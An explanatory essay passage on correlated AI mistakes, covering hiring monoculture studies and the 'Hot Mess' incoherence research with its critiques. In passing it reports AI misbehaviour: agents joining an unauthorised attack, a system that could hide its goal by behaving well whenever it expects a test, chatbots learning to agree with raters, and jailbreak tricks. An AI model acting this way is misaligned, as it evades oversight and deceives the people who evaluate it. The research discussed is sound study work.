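They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and they rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand. They treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

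Models agreed more if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they had none of these things in common. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, it was about 74 per cent. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike.

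These figures probably overstate how much of the agreement comes from the models themselves. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and people taking the same exam would also tend to pick those. In the résumé test, an unusual human rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction, which would raise the correlation. The study also doesn't compare the models' agreement with how often people agree when they are wrong. The tests on image networks and reasoning models did include people, and the machines resembled each other more than they resembled people.

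*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) traced part of the agreement between models to the training that follows pretraining. The researchers gave ten open models a job vacancy and two invented applicants, and asked which one to call for interview. One applicant appeared in eight versions, with names and graduation dates that varied the suggested race, gender and age. The researchers tested each model after pretraining and again after its later training, which raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten models from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent.

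Much of this increase may be justified, because the later training also seems to have taught the models to recognise the better-qualified applicant. But it made them 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. Qualifications can't explain that range, because the versions differed only in name and graduation date.

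Prejudice against older workers is a familiar human flaw, and a bias of 3.6 per cent is modest. Bone and colleagues compare it with a large study by Kline and others, in which employers were 2.1 per cent less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones. That bias varied a lot between employers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 per cent of the firms accounted for 46 per cent of it. A Black applicant could therefore find many firms with relatively little bias, but an older applicant would have trouble finding a model without the age bias.

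A shared model can spread machine-specific flaws in the same way. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own. If most employers used one model, people who wrote their own résumés would be at a disadvantage almost everywhere.

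### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some applicants may be unsuitable for the job, so some of these rejections may be correct.

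Sharing a model has different effects when firms compete for applicants. In another simulation, 30 firms had one vacancy each, and each of 60 applicants could accept only one job. About the same number of people found work whichever method the firms used, because a firm whose first choice went elsewhere made another offer. Applicants who got jobs were at firms they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants got several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the disadvantage of sending only a few applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

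So monoculture is not bad for applicants in every respect. But these averages come from separate rounds of hiring, and don't measure what happens to an applicant the same model rejects repeatedly.

### Why firms might choose a shared algorithm anyway

Firms can lose from monoculture too. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own recruiters, who rank candidates independently, the second firm often gets its own first choice, which is usually a better bet.

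A simplified example shows how this can leave both firms worse off. Suppose that only one of three candidates is any good. A firm's own recruiters rank that candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent. The algorithm does so 52, 30 and 18 per cent of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate:

| | Firm uses its own recruiters | Firm uses the algorithm |
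|---|---|---|
| Rival uses its own recruiters | 41.25% | 42.75% |
| Rival uses the algorithm | 40.6% | 41.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Yet when both adopt it, each has a 41.0 per cent chance, compared with 41.25 per cent if both had used their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

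The theorem shows that such a loss is possible, not that it is common or large. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the good candidate first 60 per cent of the time and second 25 per cent of the time would leave both firms better off than their recruiters did. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms hired the best-rated people most reliably with the latest models from five companies, although models drawn at random from all 20 were less correlated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies another model of hiring and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that model, but leaves the question open for others.

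### Recruiters who follow the recommendation

Many employers have a person review what the algorithm suggests. That would restore some independence if the reviewers made up their own minds. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people, who completed 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each, they had four minutes to choose three of five men for interview. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

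The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to imitate models with different amounts of bias, and based the moderate amount on how three real models ranked résumés. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | Rate at which they favoured white candidates | Rate at which people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
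| Recommend only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommend only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted extremely biased ones only slightly. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. The candidates were equally good and time was short, so it was reasonable to let a recommendation break the tie. A recruiter who saw the model pass over a clearly better person might object. But close decisions are common in hiring, and a thousand recruiters who would have split evenly on them could all lean toward the candidates one model favors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasting, where AI becomes a single source that many people consult in private.

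### Human recruiters also agree

People's mistakes are correlated too. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues give two reasons why hiring managers at different companies reject the same applicants: companies have similar needs, and managers share the same social prejudices. If human errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation in the earlier example would be more than three times what it is for independent recruiters.

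The best evidence on how correlated such decisions are in practice comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score applicants on how they play online games. These algorithms are simpler than language models. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than chance would produce. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

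The researchers compared this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. In that study, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that human hiring is more varied, but the comparison is imperfect for two reasons. The study's invented applicants may have differed less from each other than real ones do, which would give employers less to agree about. Pymetrics also reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone at every employer, even if the algorithms differ.

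### Finding a flaw once

The best argument for monoculture is that developers can correct a shared flaw everywhere at once, whereas nobody can retrain every recruiter in a country. Marin-Llobet and colleagues are alarmed about biased models, but they accept that bias may be easier to remove from machines than from people, in whom it has so far proved intractable. They propose a public register of models' biases, with tests that researchers repeat on each new version.

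Algorithms are also easier to examine. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reran the pymetrics algorithms to see how every applicant would have fared at every position, which would be impossible with human recruiters. They found that every applicant, including those the algorithms had rejected everywhere they applied, would have received a recommendation from at least one algorithm.

But a check for bias can miss it by pooling applications for different positions. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each algorithm, and its own researchers, who pooled all the applications, found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under American rules. Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, as the rules require, and found that 10.6 per cent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

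A flaw can also be hard to remove after somebody finds it, as the repairs to KataGo showed. Bone and colleagues traced the age bias in the Olmo family of models to fine-tuning on example answers. That stage of training also improved the models' ability to choose qualified applicants more than any other stage did, so a developer can't simply leave it out.

### Mixing models and prompts

Using several models restores some independence. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, it cut the share of applicants who got no interviews from 75 to around 20 per cent. But several models can provide much less independence than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 on a panel of nine language models, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas nine independent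 judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

Varying the prompt seems to help less. Kim and colleagues found that a model's résumé scores were strongly correlated across prompts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Pairs of judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A model from another developer is therefore a better check than a retrained copy of the same model, but it is still not an independent one.

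Choosing models that make different mistakes may be more useful. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the others say. It also reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but not groups of copies, and that giving each participant different evidence prevented herding. Communication between copies may also spread a mistake. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one unauthorised attack, but they had been exchanging messages, so this is poor evidence that copies working separately would all make the same mistake.

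## Long tasks: erratic mistakes or steady pursuit of a wrong goal

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. It may base hundreds of steps on an early mistake before anybody checks its work. If capable machines stay as inconsistent as people, their failures may look like industrial accidents, which are unplanned and might not happen again under the same conditions. If machines instead become consistent as they grow more capable, a system with a wrong goal would pursue it reliably, and so would every copy of that system.

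### Two systems with the same error

Suppose that a system attempts the same task many times. Let *x* be the result of one attempt, *m* the average result and *t* the target. Then

average of (*x* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*x* − *m*)²

This comes from writing *x* − *t* as (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*) and squaring it. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. "Bias" here means only the distance between the average result and the target, which need not come from a cognitive bias. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

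Two systems that estimate the weight of a parcel in grams could have the same average squared error for opposite reasons:

| | Bias | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence | Error after averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 9 | 81 | 19 | 100 | 19% | 82.9 |
| Erratic system | 3 | 9 | 91 | 100 | 91% | 18.1 |

Averaging ten independent runs divides the variance by ten but doesn't change the bias, so it removes most of the erratic system's error and very little of the steady system's. But averaging works only for things like estimates. If an agent deletes a file in one run, nine other runs in which it kept the file don't restore it.

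### Measuring incoherence in reasoning models

The idea of applying this split to AI safety comes from an essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He argued that pursuing a single well-defined goal constrains behaviour very strongly, and that this constraint should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" predicts that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. As evidence, he had one group of people rank various animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

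*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaced these opinions with measurements. The study came from the AI company Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Sohl-Dickstein also worked on it. The researchers usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and compared the results. They used two multiple-choice exams, one on difficult science and one on general knowledge, and a set of questions about matters such as the model's own survival. They also used SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software and unit tests check the result. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. For the exams, the researchers measured distances between probabilities instead of squared distances, but the error splits into two parts in the same way.

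| Comparison | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Questions that took more reasoning or more actions | Higher |
| Longer attempts at the same question | Higher, with similar accuracy |
| Larger requested reasoning budget | Slightly lower, except in Sonnet 4 |
| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | Lower |
| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | The same or higher, but the trend is noisy |

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, so the last two rows describe only the mix of errors that remained. As with the parcels, averaging o4-mini's answers reduced the variance but not the bias. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32.

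Some of the survival questions were open-ended. Sonnet 4 answered one of them, about disconnection, differently almost every time. These questions have no correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. Some of that variation may be in wording.

In the coding results, an agent that passes a unit test with probability *p* has an error of 1 − *p* on that test, a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Its incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is *p*. An agent that passes 99 times out of 100 is therefore 99 per cent incoherent on that test, and one that always fails is perfectly coherent. If long tasks were harder only in the sense that every test had a lower pass rate, incoherence would fall with length. Incoherence rose in the study, so on long tasks more of the failures came on tests that the agent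 sometimes passed.

Hägele and colleagues did not test why this happens, but they point out that random errors usually build up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects them. This can't be the whole explanation, because consistent errors build up too, and their square grows faster than the variance of random ones. Suppose each step adds a drift of 0.1 and an independent random error with a variance of 1. After *n* steps the squared bias is 0.01*n*² and the variance is *n*, so the incoherence is 1/(1 + 0.01*n*), or 91 per cent after 10 steps, 50 per cent after 100 and 9 per cent after 1,000. For incoherence to rise with length, something else has to happen, such as an early mistake that changes the rest of the run.

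### Disputes over the measure

RobertM's main complaint in the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it was almost always right. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be much better than the alternative, because any goal the model was not trained to pursue would differ between runs and over time.

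The measure supports the claim about runs but not the one about time. The researchers compared separate runs, and a reply from their side acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within one run are consistent with each other. An agent that settled on a different unauthorised goal in each run, and pursued each one competently to the end, would score as highly incoherent. The reply also conceded that the term "coherence" had confused readers, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

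The two also disagree about model size. RobertM thinks incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments, and notes that in one test of Gemma 3 it fell for four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein counts three settings, two of which show a robust increase in incoherence with intelligence. One is the survey of opinions. In the other, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger networks' bias shrank faster than their variance, so their remaining error was more incoherent. Neither setting involves a deployed language model. The claim about size therefore has much weaker support than the claim about length, which Sohl-Dickstein calls the more robust of the two.

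Even if longer reasoning goes with more erratic behaviour, it may not be the cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever the model. This kind of explanation fits the finding that incoherence fell slightly in most models when the researchers asked for more reasoning, which is hard to explain if length itself causes incoherence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

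Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the model's departure from its training objective, and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were sound, but they worry that where an objective is poor, the second part would come to dominate as greater capability shrinks the other sources of error.

The erratic system in the parcel example shows how this could happen. Suppose its bias of 3 comes entirely from a badly chosen objective, and further training cuts its variance from 91 to 1. Its error falls from 100 to 10, and its incoherence from 91 to 10 per cent. Developers who measure it against the flawed objective will see an error of 1, although the system now reliably does something slightly different from what they wanted. Similarly, if raters mildly prefer agreeable answers, a chatbot may learn to agree almost every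 time.

RobertM also objects that the paper assumes that systems don't hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a system with a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. This is right only if the system acts on its goal during the test. If it behaved well whenever it expected a test, there would be no error to divide into bias and variance.

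Incoherence may not offer much protection. A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that the essay's argument seems to assume that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. According to Sohl-Dickstein's theory, people are less coherent than simpler animals, yet people have driven many species to extinction. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking instead how much influence a system has on its environment.

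### Would a capable system correct itself?

The measurements cover models from 2025 and earlier that could not rewrite themselves. *Why will an AGI be rational?*, a forum essay, argues that a system able to modify itself would treat its own biases as flaws and remove them. Its example is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of waiting and more slowly after that. One version values an amount *A* that is *D* days away at

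*A*/(1 + *kD*)

If *k* is 0.2, £100 today is worth 100 and £110 tomorrow is worth 91.7, so the system takes the £100. If both rewards are moved 30 days into the future, they are worth 14.3 and 15.3, so the system plans to wait for the £110. After 30 days, it will take the £100 instead. A system that could predict this would have a reason to alter itself now so that it kept to the plan.

The essay makes an exception for systems strongly inclined never to change their own biases. Such a system would stay irrational however intelligent it became. The essay describes these cases as artificial and much rarer than the others, but gives no evidence of how rare they are. A commenter objects that some biases are useful heuristics when information is limited, so a system might do better to keep them. Anchoring is an example if the resource-rational account is right and the system has little time. The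 essay also assumes that a machine can remove a bias by rewriting some code. But no single line of code in a neural network produces a bias, and KataGo's developers found its misjudgement of rings very hard to train away. A more capable system might manage better, but the essay doesn't explain how.

Removing inconsistencies would not improve the goal either. The essay defines a system as more rational the more consistently its actions serve one purpose. As another comment notes, a machine that only makes paper clips would be more rational by this definition than one that also tries to keep people alive.

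A second argument relies on other people's self-interest instead of self-modification. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can lead it from A to C to B and back to A, and it will have lost three pence. Capable systems should avoid such traps, so perhaps they will end up acting as if they maximised expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out what this argument needs. A mathematical theorem guarantees such behaviour if an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions:

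- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting something else instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and will keep B when that chance is large enough.

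Bales objects that nobody has shown how to exploit an agent that violates only continuity. The nearest attempt concerns an agent that will not risk outcome C at any odds. If it must choose between outcome A minus a penny and a gamble that yields either A or C, it will pay the penny whether the chance of C is one in ten or one in a trillion. The agent gets something it wants for the penny, the removal of a risk, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss, even if the choice may look foolish.

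This defeats the simple form of the argument, but it doesn't make erratic behaviour any more likely, because an agent can refuse every risk of C with perfect consistency. Bales allows that a modified argument might work, and suggests that working out what goals a system is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than finding a formal model of how it decides.

A capable system could also keep biases that people would not recognise. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Biased AI heuistics* imagines a very capable AI that relies on a huge number of heuristics. If they were human heuristics, people might be able to understand and correct them. People could probably also spot an AI that was underconfident and changed its views too quickly, but Armstrong expects that they would have no idea about many of the others. This worry is not purely speculative, because KataGo's trouble with rings went unnoticed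 through years of expert use.

### Human weaknesses in judging values

Developers might try to avoid a wrong goal by having a system follow human judgement about what is good, but the system could then inherit the weaknesses of that judgement. People formed their sense of right and wrong in a limited range of situations and may judge badly far outside it, much as an image classifier fails on unfamiliar pictures. An extremely persuasive but wrong argument could fool people the way an adversarial picture fools a classifier. Cults and conspiracy theories show that even ordinary people can sometimes find such arguments. A capable system that searched for whatever people would approve of might find many more.

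The analogy has limits. People can reason explicitly as well as react intuitively, and when the two disagree they often notice that something is wrong. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the ones in which humans evolved, whereas a tiny change to a familiar picture can fool a network. But intuition and reasoning can go wrong in the same direction, particularly when someone wants to believe the conclusion. Nobody has measured how often this would happen under pressure from a system more persuasive than any person.

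If it did happen, making the system more consistent would not help. It would reliably give people what they had approved, and since the same people would judge the results, the error might not appear in any measurement.

### Checks designed for human mistakes

People have built many safeguards against human error. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, mention casinos that rotate their dealers, hospital staff who write on the correct limb before surgery, and double-entry bookkeeping. These safeguards depend on knowing roughly when to expect a mistake. People tend to err at the edges of their knowledge or when they are tired, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong and may admit to not knowing calculus. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model's mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects and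 come with full confidence. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, so a reviewer who checks only the difficult parts of its work would miss mistakes in the easy parts.

Language models' mistakes are less random than this suggests. Models do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, and models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer. Their mistakes cluster in places where a human reviewer would not think to look.

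Schneier and Sanders also describe mistakes that look more human. A small change in the wording of a question can alter a model's answer, as it can in an opinion poll. Models tend to give familiar place names such as "America" when the correct answer is more obscure, which may resemble the availability heuristic. They retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. Some tricks that get models to break their rules would also work on people, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, but others would not, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters.

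They propose two remedies. Developers could train models to make mistakes more like people's, for instance by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily, so that existing safeguards would catch the mistakes that remain. Or users could adopt checks that people would never tolerate, such as asking the same question many times in different words and combining the answers. Repetition mainly reduces variance, so it would help a great deal with the erratic parcel system but hardly at all with the steady one. An agent should repeat the question before taking an action that nobody can undo, while there are still only plans to compare.

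### Dangers outside the assigned task

Some dangerous omissions are consistent, so repeating the task is unlikely to reveal them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) takes its idea from experiments on inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one task miss something obvious. In one, 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla the experimenters had added.

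Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios in text, each with a nodule in the lung and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each scenario with different instructions. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they reported the danger:

| Model | Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule | Asked for all significant findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | about 100% |
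| GPT-4o mini | 9% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | about 100% |

When the instruction forbade the models to mention anything except the nodule, none ever reported the danger, which shows little except that they obeyed. The request for a work-up is more troubling because doctors ordinarily make such requests, and it doesn't forbid mentioning anything. Across seven models, its effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one flagship model usually reported the danger anyway.

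In a second experiment, Shin added a visible object, such as a yellow star, to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When Shin asked the four models to report everything in the picture, they mentioned the star in 79 to 96 per cent of cases.

Shin argues that following instructions is not a rival explanation, since the people in the original experiments also missed things because of what they had been told to do. The behaviour is similar, but the cause is probably different, because people have limited attention and Shin accepts that language models do not have the same bottleneck. A model may have learned to answer only the question it was asked.

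The same remedy could work for both. Eleven out of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in an eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma, so a second doctor asked the same question would probably have missed them too. Shin asked a separate model to look for anything important, and in a test of 24 scenarios it recovered every finding that the first model had left out. The test is small, the scenarios are invented, and other language models judged most of the answers. Still, it suggests that asking a second reader a different question helps more than repeating the first one.

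### Correcting errors that people would find strange

A different approach is to correct the machine's worst mistakes automatically after it makes them. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) classify an image classifier's confusion of two dog breeds as a human-like error and its mistaking a cat for a dog as a non-human error. In medical images, they count any confusion between benign and malignant as non-human, though they admit that people make some of these errors too.

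Their method adds two small programs to an existing classifier. The first uses the probabilities that the classifier gave to each category to predict whether its answer is wrong. If so, the second predicts whether the error is human-like or non-human. The system keeps the answer if the error is human-like, and otherwise switches to the most probable category in the opposite group, for example from the most likely breed of dog to the most likely breed of cat. The extra steps add less than 2 per cent to the running time.

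| Images | Non-human errors before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1,843 | 1,702 | −7.7% |
| Skin lesions | 220 | 145 | −34.1% |
| Prostate tissue | 191 | 167 | −12.6% |

These gains are modest, partly because the first program is poor at spotting mistakes. It scored between 0.09 and 0.42 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The result for skin lesions also looks safer than it is. Correction reduced the number of benign lesions the classifier called malignant from 153 to 75, but the number of malignant lesions it called benign rose from 67 to 70. For prostate tissue, the method reduced missed cancers from 136 images to 115. A hospital considering such a system would need separate figures for the two kinds of error, because a false alarm usually leads to another test and a missed cancer may not.
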